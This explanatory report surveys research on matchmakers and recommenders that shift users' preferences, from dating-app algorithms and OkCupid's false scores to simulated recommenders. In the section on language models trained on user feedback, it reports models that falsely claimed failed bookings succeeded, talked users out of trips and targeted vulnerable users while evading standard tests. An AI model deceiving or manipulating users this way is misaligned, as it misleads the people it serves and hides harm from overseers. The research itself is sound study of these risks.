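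Applicants to German universities still receive offers one after another. According to Hochschulstart's checklist for the 2026 summer semester, *SfH Checkliste SoSe 2026*, offer dates vary by program. Hochschulstart advises applicants to rank their applications before a set date, after which the rankings begin to determine which offers they can keep. For the following winter semester, Hochschule München gives 22 July as the ranking deadline, about three weeks before it expects to release its own applicant list.

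A ranking made before any offers arrive can't reflect the order in which they come. But students then have to compare programs without knowing which will admit them, so they may again waste visits on programs that turn them down. Ranking early also doesn't completely remove the effect of timing, since students can still accept an offer directly when it arrives.

Batching works only if students have enough time after the release. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (Chen, Pereyra and Zhu, 2025) shows in theory that time limits can make a mechanism that runs in stages produce a worse result than ordinary student-proposing deferred acceptance. Its evidence from university admissions in Inner Mongolia suggests that time limits can prevent such a mechanism from reaching a stable matching, leaving some students better off and others worse off. The German proposal differs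 in detail, but a batch released two days before the deadline would leave Mira no weekend for a visit.

A common release date also leaves the operator in control of the order in which offers appear. If ten offers arrive together, a student with time for one visit may well visit the program listed first. To remove that influence too, the clearinghouse could list the offers in the student's own ranking order or shuffle them separately for each student.

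## Simulated recommenders that learned to shift preferences

Simulations can show a learner discovering how to influence people, which the German admissions case could not because nobody was optimizing the order of offers. Researchers program simulated users, with a rule for how their preferences respond to what they see, and then let a recommender learn by trial and error. The researchers can read the simulated users' preferences at every step. In several such simulations the recommender learned to shift those preferences, but the users were choosing among items such as news stories, not among people who could refuse them.

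### Learning about preferences that never move

Research on learning in matching markets mostly treats the matchmaker's task as a bandit problem. In the standard example, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide his plays between finding out which one pays best and playing it. A matchmaker likewise has to try out pairings to learn who suits whom.

A recent example comes from Lin, Mauras and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets*. They write the value of job *j* to worker *i* in round *t* as

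*U*ᵢⱼ(*t*) = *θ*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) lists the job's features, such as its pay, and *θ*ᵢ lists the weight the worker puts on each. The matchmaker receives the features and, after each match, a noisy measure of the value. From these it must estimate the weights, which stay the same in every round. It is given the employers' rankings of the workers, which are also fixed.

Lin and colleagues call the workers' preferences dynamic, but only the jobs change. Suppose a worker puts a weight of 0.5 on pay and 0.2 on interest. A job that scores 0.6 for pay and 0.5 for interest is worth 0.40 to her, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.9 is worth 0.38. If the second job's pay score rises to 0.5, that job is worth 0.43 and her ranking reverses, although her weights, *θ*, are unchanged.

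The matchmaker's score is its regret, the total difference between what a worker would have got in the stable matching that is best for workers and what she actually got. The matchmaker cannot alter *θ*, so the model does not allow it to reshape preferences. If it did, regret would be a poor measure. A matchmaker that persuaded every worker to prefer the job she already had would make its chosen matching the best stable one, so its regret would be zero.

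Roy, Sunar and Swaminathan (2026) go further in *Data-Driven Dynamic Assortment in Online Platforms* by having the platform learn about both sides. Customers choose from a list of sellers, and each seller later accepts at most one of the customers who chose it. They compare their algorithm with an operator who knows everyone's choice parameters from the start. Neither the algorithm nor the operator can change those parameters.

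### Simulated users with movable tastes

One has to look at content recommenders to find a model in which the system can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues built an early and unusually complete one. It represents both users' tastes and items as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between her taste and the item, so it is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The users' initial tastes cluster around 130°.

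At each step the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one. Her chance of picking item *x* is proportional to

(share of *x* in the selection) × *e*^(*β* × engagement with *x*)

The number *β* measures how consistently a simulated user chooses what she likes. Carroll and colleagues made it depend on the angle that represents her tastes, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If half the items match her taste exactly and half are at right angles to it, she picks a matching item 73% of the time when *β* is 1 and 98% when *β* is 4. People whose tastes lie near 270° are more predictable, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

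The users' tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user expects later selections to exaggerate the current mix, so if 60% of the items are of one kind and 40% of another, she expects about 77% and 23% next time. She then leans towards tastes that would let her enjoy what she expects to see, so someone who sees mostly jazz gradually comes to like jazz more. The shift is gradual because she gives most weight to her current tastes.

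Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders on these users by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. One recommender was rewarded only for engagement at the current step, while the other was also rewarded for future engagement, discounted by just 1% for each further step. Both received running estimates of the users' preferences to speed up training, but neither was instructed to change those preferences.

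The long-horizon recommender moved users far from where they started and gathered them in the region of the circle around the higher peak. The short-horizon recommender had a much weaker effect in the same direction. When selections were random, users drifted the other way, towards 80°.

The table shows the total engagement from each recommender's selections, measured first by users' preferences at the time, then by their initial preferences and by those they would have developed with random selections. The last two rows show recommenders trained with a penalty.

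| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-selection preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

Lengthening the horizon raised engagement by 31%. By the users' initial preferences, though, what they ended up choosing was worth slightly less than nothing.

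The recommender clearly learned to reshape preferences because its objective rewarded doing so. But Carroll and colleagues hand-coded both the rule that let tastes move and the region that made moving them increase its reward. They acknowledge choosing a setup in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. The simulation shows what a learner will do if people's tastes move this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

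Other simulations rest on somewhat firmer assumptions. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learning algorithm came to polarize its users. The simulated users became more extreme when they saw opposing political views, an effect that a 2018 study had found among real people on social media. The designers still decided how the effect would work in the simulation.

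Two features of Carroll's simulations also limit how far the results apply to matching. The simulated users must always pick something, but in a matching market the most important preference is often whether a partner is better than no partner. The simulations also define "preferences" as whatever drives a user's choice at that moment, so the shifts could be what a real person would experience as a passing mood.

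### Penalizing the shift

Carroll and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. An operator would want to know how a new recommender will change people before releasing it, so the researchers trained a model of the users on records of past behavior. They used 7,500 of their 10,000 records for training. Each record contained ten selections and the user's choices from them.

The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history. An assumed choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick next, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, the operator has it make a selection, samples the user's choice from the model's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. On users it had not seen, the model estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

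The next step is to decide which changes to trust. Carroll and colleagues call these "safe shifts" and use two. The first is no change from the initial preferences *u*₀. The second is the change that would have happened with random selections, which they call the natural shift and which leads to preferences *n*ₜ at step *t*. Write *r*ₜ(*u*) for the engagement with the item the user picks at step *t*, judged by preferences *u*, and *u*ₜ for her actual preferences. The penalized recommender maximizes the expected total of

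*r*ₜ(*u*ₜ) − *ν*₁[*r*ₜ(*u*ₜ) − *r*ₜ(*u*₀)] − *ν*₂[*r*ₜ(*u*ₜ) − *r*ₜ(*n*ₜ)]

Each bracket is the part of her engagement that exists only because her preferences differ from a safe version of them, and *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set how much that costs. Collecting terms gives

(1 − *ν*₁ − *ν*₂) *r*ₜ(*u*ₜ) + *ν*₁ *r*ₜ(*u*₀) + *ν*₂ *r*ₜ(*n*ₜ)

The experiments set both penalties to ⅓, so the three judgments count equally. The formula allows a user's tastes to change, and lowers the recommender's score only when she picks things she would have enjoyed less with her initial or natural preferences.

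With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines, and the sum of the three measures rose from 6.3 to 16.1. Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the short-horizon recommender got without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but an operator paid for engagement would be unlikely to adopt the penalty voluntarily.

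The penalty still worked when they trained the recommender entirely on the learned model of users and then tested it on the simulated users themselves. The sum was 15.5, compared with 3.4 for a recommender trained the same way without the penalty. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. Its estimate of the sum was only 0.4 off for the penalized recommender, but for the unpenalized one it was 7.2, more than twice the true figure. These estimates ranked the two correctly but made the more harmful recommender look much better than it was. A likely reason is that half of the model's training records came from mostly random selections, so the data included few users under sustained pressure in one direction.

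If the users had been real, nobody could have checked these errors against the users' actual preferences. The method infers preferences from choices by assuming a rule for how users choose, and poor predictions may reveal that the rule is wrong.

### Which preferences should count

The two safe shifts can assign different values to the same item. Random selections moved users' preferences from about 130° towards 80°. An item at 130° is worth 1 to a user who has kept her initial taste, but only 0.64 to one whose taste has moved all the way to 80°. Weighting the two baselines therefore requires a judgment about which version of the user the recommender should serve, and data on her choices cannot settle it.

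Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see everything on offer and had full control over how their own tastes developed. They use random selections as a practical substitute. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because this baseline ignores whether the user welcomes the change. The baseline would be even odder on a dating app, because random profiles would bring many more rejections, and being rejected also changes what people will accept. Each person's "natural" preferences would then partly reflect the effects of using an app that matched people badly.

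In the four-person market, suppose A1 and B2 each rate being unmatched at 0, and rate each other at −1 before the matchmaker influences them and +1 afterwards. A penalty based on their initial preferences subtracts 2*ν* from the matchmaker's score for each of them. Their match adds 1 point, so influencing them lowers the score overall once *ν* is above ¼. But the penalty would be just as large if the two had discovered for themselves that they suited each other.

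Another approach removes the recommender's incentive to influence people's preferences without trying to keep them fixed. Ashton and Franklin describe work by Everitt and colleagues in which the recommender serves the preferences a user would have had if she had never used it. It can't affect those preferences, so it gains nothing by changing her actual ones. The drawback is that a user who is glad her tastes have changed keeps getting recommendations based on the tastes she would otherwise have had.

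Ashton and Franklin would rather have the recommender consult people. It could warn them how an item tends to change those who see it, as film classification warns about content, and it could show them what it has inferred about their tastes and let them reject it. They think people's preferences about their own preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. They admit that a recommender could target those deeper preferences too, and so get people to consent to all its other changes. None of the eight definitions compared in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* solved the problem either.

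### When a short horizon is not enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a short horizon, the obvious safeguard if a long one rewards influence, can fail even when each learner counts only its immediate reward.

In one test, each learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, whichever move it makes then.

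| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

A learner that cares only about the present should always defect, because defecting earns half a point more in either row. Simple short-horizon learners did defect almost every time. Cooperating gives up some reward now for more later, just as showing A1 and B2 to each other gives up some of today's matches for better ones later.

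Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. But learners that had cooperated in the previous round scored a point more in the comparison, so the procedure copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

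One learner, which used Q-learning, failed without any such procedure. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that follows each action. The learner mostly repeated its previous action, so it usually got 0 when it cooperated and −½ when it defected. Cooperation could therefore look at least as good as defection, even though defecting gives a higher reward in any given round. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

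A matchmaker could become optimized for longer-term results in the same way. Suppose an operator trains several versions to maximize same-day matches, runs each in a different city for a month and keeps the one that makes the most matches. No version was trained to increase later matches, but the operator's choice favors whatever raised the month's total, including any change in what people will accept.

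Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner invests in one copy, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but did not work well in their other experiment, a simulated news service whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it put at the top. In that experiment, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. The additional drift appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak system could miss drift that a stronger one would cause.

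A short horizon also doesn't prevent influence that raises the recommender's reward immediately. Nor does it prevent accidental influence, as the drift in preferences under Carroll's short-horizon recommender shows.

### Language models trained on their users' reactions

Chatbots can learn to influence users when the reward comes within a conversation or two. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users in exchanges of one or two turns. In one setting, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. By design, users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also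 tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw little further increase in harmful behavior, which they attribute to unstable training.

More worryingly, when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and target them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this. An average over all users could hide the same kind of targeting on a dating app.

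In another setting, the model's booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned to make users doubt whether they wanted the trip. A job platform's assistant that was rewarded for good ratings might likewise learn to make applicants less interested in employers who never reply to them.

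In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly to attract the heart emoji that users can attach to its messages, then randomly assigned real users to different versions. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on this goal and by 28% with a larger one. The chatbot became more bubbly, and when the researchers gave this goal too much weight, it began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a chat warmly, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. The experiment measured reactions, which can rise without any change in what users want.

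In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete to win over a simulated audience of 20 characters. One model, trained to write sales pitches from the audience's choices and comments, won about 56% of its contests with the untrained version. Real people also preferred its pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Other tasks had larger increases. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the other model's posts became more accurate. A tool that writes dating profiles or job advertisements would face similar competition. However, this kind of harm misleads people about a product without changing what they want.

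*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a user well could gradually shift her preferences in commercially useful directions while appearing to serve them. The paper calls this "preference laundering" but does not test for it in an experiment. The studies with real people did not test whether their preferences had changed, or whether any change lasted after they stopped using the system.

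### Schools that spoil their own predictions

Participants in two-sided markets could also manipulate the learner. In *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation*, Ionescu, Du and colleagues (2021) simulated a school system in which students use predictions to decide where to apply.

1. A program predicts how well each student would do at each school, from the results of similar students there in recent years.
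2. Students combine the predictions with their own impressions and rank the schools. A student who thought two schools equally good, at 80, might see a prediction of 100 for one of them and raise it to 90.
3. A matching procedure assigns students to schools.
4. Each school decides how much to help its students, and their results feed into the next predictions.

The students are new each year, but the schools return, and a school can use step 4 to influence who applies later. Results run from 0 to 5. A school's payoff from a student is her final result minus 0.95 for each point the school raised her level. Helping a student from 0 to 5 gives the school 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. Stopping at 4.8 gives it 4.8 − 4.56 = 0.24, only 0.01 less. But similar students will then see a prediction of 4.8 for this school and 5 for the others, and will rank it lower. If a student who enters at level 3 takes one of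 their places, the school gets 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 by helping her reach 5.

Ionescu and colleagues call a system "interaction-proof" if returning participants cannot gain by treating their matches worse than would be best in the short run. Deferred acceptance did not meet this standard. When there were as many places as students and a lottery set the schools' priorities, a school that neglected weak students increased its payoff by more than half. Students still could not gain by ranking schools dishonestly, but the schools were manipulating the evidence students used to rank them.

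Under two of the matching procedures, schools gained more from neglecting weak students as predictions became more accurate and students trusted them more. They gained nothing significant when predictions were noisy and students only half trusted them. One school's neglect also gave others a reason to go further. In a simulation with two schools, each cut its help for weak students further than the other until neither gave any. Both schools ended up worse off than when they started, and average student results fell by 43.2%, with the weakest students bearing the whole loss.

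When students chose in order of their entry exam results, the schools had no reason to drive any away by treating them badly. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that designers who use accurate predictions should consider letting the returning side, here the schools, state its preferences openly. That would reduce the incentive for bad treatment, though schools may then turn down the students they would otherwise have driven away.

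The schools changed students' beliefs, and those beliefs were correct, because a weak student would do worse at a school that neglected students like her. The steering came from the schools, which are one side of the market. The program only predicted results and had no objective that changing anyone's preferences could serve.

### One learner and two sides

None of these experiments shows a single learner shifting the preferences of both sides of a market. Carroll's simulation could be extended to cover this case by replacing the items with a second group of users, whose preferences can also shift and who can also refuse a match. The recommender's reward would then be the number of pairs who accept each other.

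Such a learner would have a harder search than Carroll's recommender, which earned a little more engagement for each small shift in one user's tastes and so could improve gradually. With two people who refuse each other, like A1 and B2, a learner would get no reward until it had shifted both people's preferences. If a simple learner failed to find this strategy, that would be only weak evidence that a better one would fail too.

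The baseline would also be harder to define. Estimating what women on a dating app would have wanted without the recommender requires knowing how men would have treated them without it, and the recommender may have changed the men's behavior too. Removing its influence from one side at a time would leave some of that influence in the comparison, so the simulation would have to rerun the whole market without the recommender.

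## A dating app that plans around users becoming choosier

In the simulations, researchers chose how users changed. Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, measured how real users change and built the result into a dating app's matchmaker. People who had just gained a match were less likely to like the next profile they saw. The new algorithm plans around this, and in tests on whole cities it produced at least 27% more matches than the app's own algorithm. But the choosiness seems to pass quickly, and planning around it probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

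### How recent matches affect the next like

The app, owned by an American company, had roughly 800,000 active users in more than 150 local markets. Each user saw three to nine profiles a day, usually three, and decided whether to like each one. Nobody saw the same profile twice. Two people could match even if they liked each other on different days. If Sam likes Nora before she has seen him, he joins her backlog of unseen admirers. Admirers are valuable to the matchmaker because Nora matches with one as soon as she likes him back.

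In the model, the value to user *i* of matching with user *j* on day *t* is

*U*ᵢⱼₜ = *β* · *X*ᵢⱼ + *γM*ᵢₜ + *ξ*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *X*ᵢⱼ describes the two profiles and how they fit together, including the age gap and whether the two share a religion. *M*ᵢₜ is the number of matches *i* has gained since the last day *i* logged in. *ξ*ᵢₜ covers everything else going on in *i*'s life at the time, and *ε*ᵢⱼₜ is chance. User *i* likes *j* if this value is higher than the value of passing. If *γ* is negative, each recent match makes *i* less likely to like anybody. Rios and colleagues call this the history effect.

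The matchmaker aims to maximize the expected total number of matches over a fixed number of days. Because of the history effect, it can't plan each day separately. Matches from the profiles it shows on Monday make people choosier on Tuesday.

### Extra matches with inactive admirers

Comparing users who have many recent matches with users who have few would be misleading. Someone who has just had a good date outside the app may be picky for a fortnight. She likes few people each time she logs in, so she gets few matches. Few matches and few likes then go together, which hides any tendency for matches to reduce likes. The researchers also couldn't assign matches at random, because a match needs a like from the other person.

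A change in the app's rules gave Rios and colleagues another way to test this. Until 17 May 2019, the app showed users only those admirers who had logged in during the previous 45 days. From then on it could show inactive admirers too. The researchers compared 6,412 users who saw an inactive admirer with 8,398 similar users who had inactive admirers but did not see them, for example because the admirers had switched off their profiles or moved to another region. Those reasons had nothing to do with how picky the user was that week.

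Users who saw an inactive admirer gained about 0.23 more matches on average. Rios and colleagues used these users' likes at the next login to estimate that each extra match cut the chance of liking a new profile by 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The regression results in their earlier draft confirm that the figures are percentage points. Users liked about 40% of the profiles they saw, so each extra match reduced likes by roughly a twelfth to a sixth. *Cupid's Code* (Gilbert, 2022), an article from Stanford's business school, gives the range as 8 to 15 percent.

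If each match lowers the chance of a like by 5 percentage points, the two groups' like rates should differ by only about 1 point (0.23 matches × 5 points), so the groups need to be alike in every other way. After weighting, they did not differ significantly on any characteristic the researchers measured. However, one group had seen an inactive admirer, often an attractive one, and that alone might raise a person's standards. The researchers controlled for the profiles each user had seen. When they also controlled for how attractive the new matches were, the history effect was larger.

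Inactive admirers had also stopped using the app, so gaining a match could not change how they treated other users in the comparison. An active person who gains a match becomes choosier too, and may then treat those users differently. In the three days or so that the study allowed, users could not tell that their new matches were inactive.

### Saving a likely match for later

Suppose Nora normally likes 40% of the profiles she sees, and each match since her last session lowers that by 5 percentage points. She has two new matches when she logs in today, so her chance of liking a profile is 30%. The app can show her two profiles, one today and one tomorrow. One is Sam, who has already liked her. The other is a stranger who would like her back with 10% probability, but his answer would come only after tomorrow. Today's two matches will no longer count tomorrow, because they came before today's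 session.

| Order | Expected matches from today's profile | Expected matches from tomorrow's profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, then the stranger | 0.3 | 0.385 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.34 |
| The stranger, then Sam | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

The app should wait to show Sam to Nora. She is at her choosiest today, and if they matched, she would be choosier tomorrow as well. That possibility lowers tomorrow's chance of a match from 0.4 to 0.385. A matchmaker that counted only today's matches would show him immediately, because 0.3 is much more than 0.03.

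The table assumes that Nora logs in on both days. If only these two days count, waiting is better only when her chance of logging in tomorrow is above about 75%. In the Houston data that the researchers used for their simulations, the average daily chance of logging in was 37% for women and 54% for men. A matchmaker that plans over more days can wait more often, since it can show her Sam whenever she comes back.

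The real algorithm has to solve this problem for all users at once. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a shortcut that plans only one day ahead. Each day it searches for the profiles that maximize expected matches today and tomorrow, minus a penalty for increasing users' counts of recent matches. The penalty accounts for the likes lost on later days because of those matches. The algorithm then fills each user's list, following the company's rules about what a list must contain.

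In simulations, the algorithm kept users' like rates steady in two ways. As a user's recent matches increased, it showed more attractive profiles and held back admirers, unless too many were waiting. Rios gives similar advice in *Swipe Left or Swipe Right?* (2022), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the study. He says that if a user has had many matches recently, the app should save the profiles likely to produce a match and show less likely ones in the meantime.

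### How much the planning adds

Rios and colleagues simulated a week in Houston with 852 women and 865 men. They used real profiles and their earlier estimates of how likely a user was to like a given profile. Everyone saw three profiles at each login. The table gives averages over 100 runs, though the figure for the app's own algorithm is approximate.

| Algorithm | Matches in a week |
|---|---|
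| The app's own | about 530 |
| New algorithm, ignoring the history effect | 717 |
| New algorithm, with like chances updated for recent matches | 718 |
| New algorithm, with a penalty for new matches as well | 760 |

Across the simulations, the new algorithm beat the app's own by 20% to 45%. About four-fifths of the improvement came from better estimates of who would like whom and from considering whether the other person would like them back. The other fifth came from accounting for the history effect, and nearly all of that came from planning ahead. Knowing that users like Nora are choosier today added fewer than two matches in the whole market, while avoiding making people choosier added about 41.

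The researchers programmed the simulated users to follow the history effect. The extra 41 matches therefore depend on the estimate from 2019 being right, and on people behaving the same way when an algorithm acts on it every day.

### Testing on whole cities

A test that gives a new algorithm to a random half of users and compares them with the rest can be badly misleading in a two-sided market, because users in the two halves meet each other. Suppose each half would normally have 100 matches, and the new algorithm only moves 10 matches to the half that uses it from the half that doesn't. The test would show 110 matches against 90, an apparent gain of 22%, although the total hadn't changed. Economists call this interference. The history effect adds to it, because someone who gains a match through the new algorithm becomes choosier towards users in both halves.

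Rios and colleagues therefore compared whole markets, since users in different markets rarely meet. They picked Houston at random from the three largest markets in Texas and ran their algorithm there for a week in August 2020, while Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth kept the old one.

| Market | Matches, week before | Matches, test week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 704 | 890 | +186 |
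| Austin | 901 | 836 | −65 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 1,113 | 1,168 | +55 |

The two comparison markets lost an average of 5 matches, so the estimated gain in Houston is 191 matches, or 27% of the 704 it had the week before. A second experiment, which used the new algorithm in Austin, found a gain at least as large. The company's rules still determined most of each user's list, and in Houston the algorithm could freely choose only 38% of the profiles.

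Users in Houston gave about 9% fewer likes in the test week than in the week before, but they got more matches. The old algorithm had favored profiles of people a user would like, whether or not those people would like the user back.

The new algorithm might also have been using up admirers who had accumulated under the old one, in which case the gain would soon have faded. Of the 890 matches, 839 came from the backlog. But 49% of all matches came from likes given that same week, up from 38% the week before, so the algorithm was largely drawing on likes that it was itself generating.

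Each experiment treated only one market, so a local event could produce a misleading result. As a check, Rios and colleagues compared Houston with all the app's other markets that had at least 400 matches a week. Houston's improvement was more than twice the next largest, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the experiments compared the complete new algorithm with the old one, so only the simulations indicate how much the planning contributed.

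### Less time, higher hopes or different tastes

Rios and colleagues suggest two reasons why a match might make people choosier. Nora may have less time for new conversations, or she may feel more optimistic about getting a date soon. Users became choosier even after matching with the inactive admirers, who had not logged in for at least 45 days, so few of them can have taken up much of anyone's time. That fits optimism better, although Nora might also keep time free for replies that never come. There is also separate evidence that dating-app users become choosier when they believe they have more potential matches, and less choosy when they believe they have more competition.

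Neither explanation involves a change in taste. If Nora is busy or hopeful, she may still rank Sam where she did before among the men she has seen, but expect more from anyone she likes. The timing also suggests that users' willingness to like people changes only temporarily, and nothing in the study suggests otherwise. The study measured likes at the next login, a few days later at most. Of the measures of past activity tested, only matches since the last session had a sizeable, statistically significant effect. In the earlier draft, older matches were more weakly associated with likes than recent ones.

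Whether waiting is good for Nora depends on which explanation is right. If she would turn Sam down today because she is busy, showing him later helps them both. If she would turn him down because two matches have raised her hopes, the delay lets those hopes fade so that she will accept someone she would have refused. Her lower standards might be more realistic, though. In the quasi-experiment, users' new matches had stopped using the app, so any hopes users placed in them were mostly mistaken.

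The objective rewards managing people's willingness, and a horizon of two days can be enough. Unlike an operator that profits when people keep searching, this app delays matches only to produce more of them. But the same calculation favors keeping users slightly short of matches, since they are most willing when they have gained none since their last login.

Every match makes two people choosier, one on each side of the market, and the penalty counts both. Rios and colleagues had too little data to estimate the effect for men and women separately, so one side may respond more strongly than the other. Each user's willingness depends on that user's own recent matches, so the matchmaker doesn't have to win over two people at once, as it does in the four-person market.

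People designed this influence. They suspected a history effect, measured it, wrote it into the model and chose the size of the penalty, which they could set to zero. The parts fitted to data predict only likes and logins.

### Later algorithms mostly hold preferences fixed

The direct sequel, *The Dating Heuristic* (Rios and Torrico, 2023), lets the chance of a like depend on a user's whole history, including past likes, matches and likes from others that the user hasn't answered. Rios and Torrico simulated several versions of this dependence, including one in which users became choosier after matching and another in which they lost interest as they spent longer on the app. A new version of the algorithm made more matches than the alternatives in every case. But when it plans today's and tomorrow's profiles, it assumes that the chance of a like will be the same tomorrow, so it doesn't account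 for how today's profiles will change that chance.

Rios and Torrico also prove that, over two periods, the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible expected number of matches. For more than two periods, one version of this guarantee requires that the probability of one user liking another never changes.

Other recent work leaves out the history effect. Tomita estimates preferences once, from past responses on a large dating platform, and then simulates matches between users whose preferences stay the same. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* also simulates matching with fixed preferences. Kishimoto and colleagues let past matches affect whether a user stays on the platform, but they keep the chance that two particular people match fixed. If their findings and the history effect both held, a platform would face a trade-off,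 because another match would make a user more likely to stay but less willing to like anyone else.

*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. CoupLink ranks women by the usual product of the two sides' chances of liking each other, multiplied by the chances that both log in. This sends too many men to the same few women, so the paper's algorithm stops recommending a woman once her expected matches for the day reach 1.5.

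They also give a match less value when the woman has many others, because they assume she will pursue only one a day. If she expects *μ* matches, each counts as (1 − *e*^(−*μ*)) / *μ*, which is 0.43 when *μ* is 2. This adjustment reflects how a woman's limited time reduces the value of a match after it has formed, whereas in the history effect, limited time may stop her from liking anyone new.

To avoid interference, Sekiya and colleagues also compared whole regions. For two weeks in January 2026, they used the new algorithm in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and the old one in Kansai and Tokai. Women received more likes, but the number of matches did not detectably change. When the researchers excluded the most sought-after 0.1% of women each day, the rest were slightly more likely to get at least one match. Because only one region got the new algorithm, the researchers treat their significance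 tests as only suggestive.

They describe the 2022 study as "a notable exception" for including effects that depend on a user's history. Their own algorithm takes the predicted chances as given. CoupLink updates its prediction models every day, so if a woman became choosier after several matches, the system could learn this from her behavior and adjust. But it isn't designed to prevent her from becoming choosier or to wait for the choosiness to pass.

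## OkCupid's false compatibility scores

The app that Rios and colleagues studied adapted to changes in its users' willingness to like people. OkCupid, another American dating service, tried to change that willingness by lying to users about how compatible they were. When badly matched pairs saw a score of 90%, 17% of first messages led to a conversation, compared with 10% when they saw their true score. People evidently act on what a matchmaker tells them. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the pairs liked each other more, and it did not test whether their tastes changed.

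### How OkCupid calculated a match

Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* how the site calculates compatibility scores. Users answer questions, give the answers they would want from a partner and rate how much each question matters, from irrelevant (0 points) to mandatory (250). Suppose Leo gives 50 points to a question about religion and 10 to one about films. If Ines gives the answer he wants only on religion, she gets 50 of his 60 points, or 83%. The site calculates how well Leo suits Ines in the same way, then takes the square root of the product of the two percentages.

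A 30% match can therefore mean that neither person suits the other, or that only one does. If Ines suits Leo at 90% and he suits her at 10%, their score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%.

### What the false scores did

OkCupid's staff knew that pairs with high scores talked more, but perhaps only because users believed the scores. Christian Rudder, one of the founders, described a test of this in a July 2014 blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). OkCupid first took pairs with a true score of 30% and told them it was 90%. *Does homogamy matter* (Wade, 2014) describes a fuller version that OkCupid ran next. It showed pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% a random score, which was wrong two-thirds of the time. OkCupid counted four messages as a conversation.

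The conversation rates below come from CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014). The first-message rates come from Malysz, who cites Forbes. Rudder's summary of the full results covers only conversations, so the table has no first-message rates for good matches.

| True score | Score shown | Chance of a first message | Chance that a first message led to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
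| 30% | 30% | 14.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 16.9% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | – | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | – | 20% |

For bad matches, multiplying the two rates gives about 14 conversations per 1,000 chances to write when users saw the true score, and 29 when they saw the false one. The false score roughly doubled the number of conversations, mostly by making a first message more likely to lead to one.

The formula did identify better matches, but roughly half of its apparent success came from users seeing the score. When users saw honest scores, good matches beat bad ones by 10 percentage points (20% against 10%). When both kinds of pair saw the same score, good matches led by only 6 points (both shown 30%) or 3 points (both shown 90%). An analyst with only ordinary data, where the scores are honest, might have credited the formula with the full 10 points.

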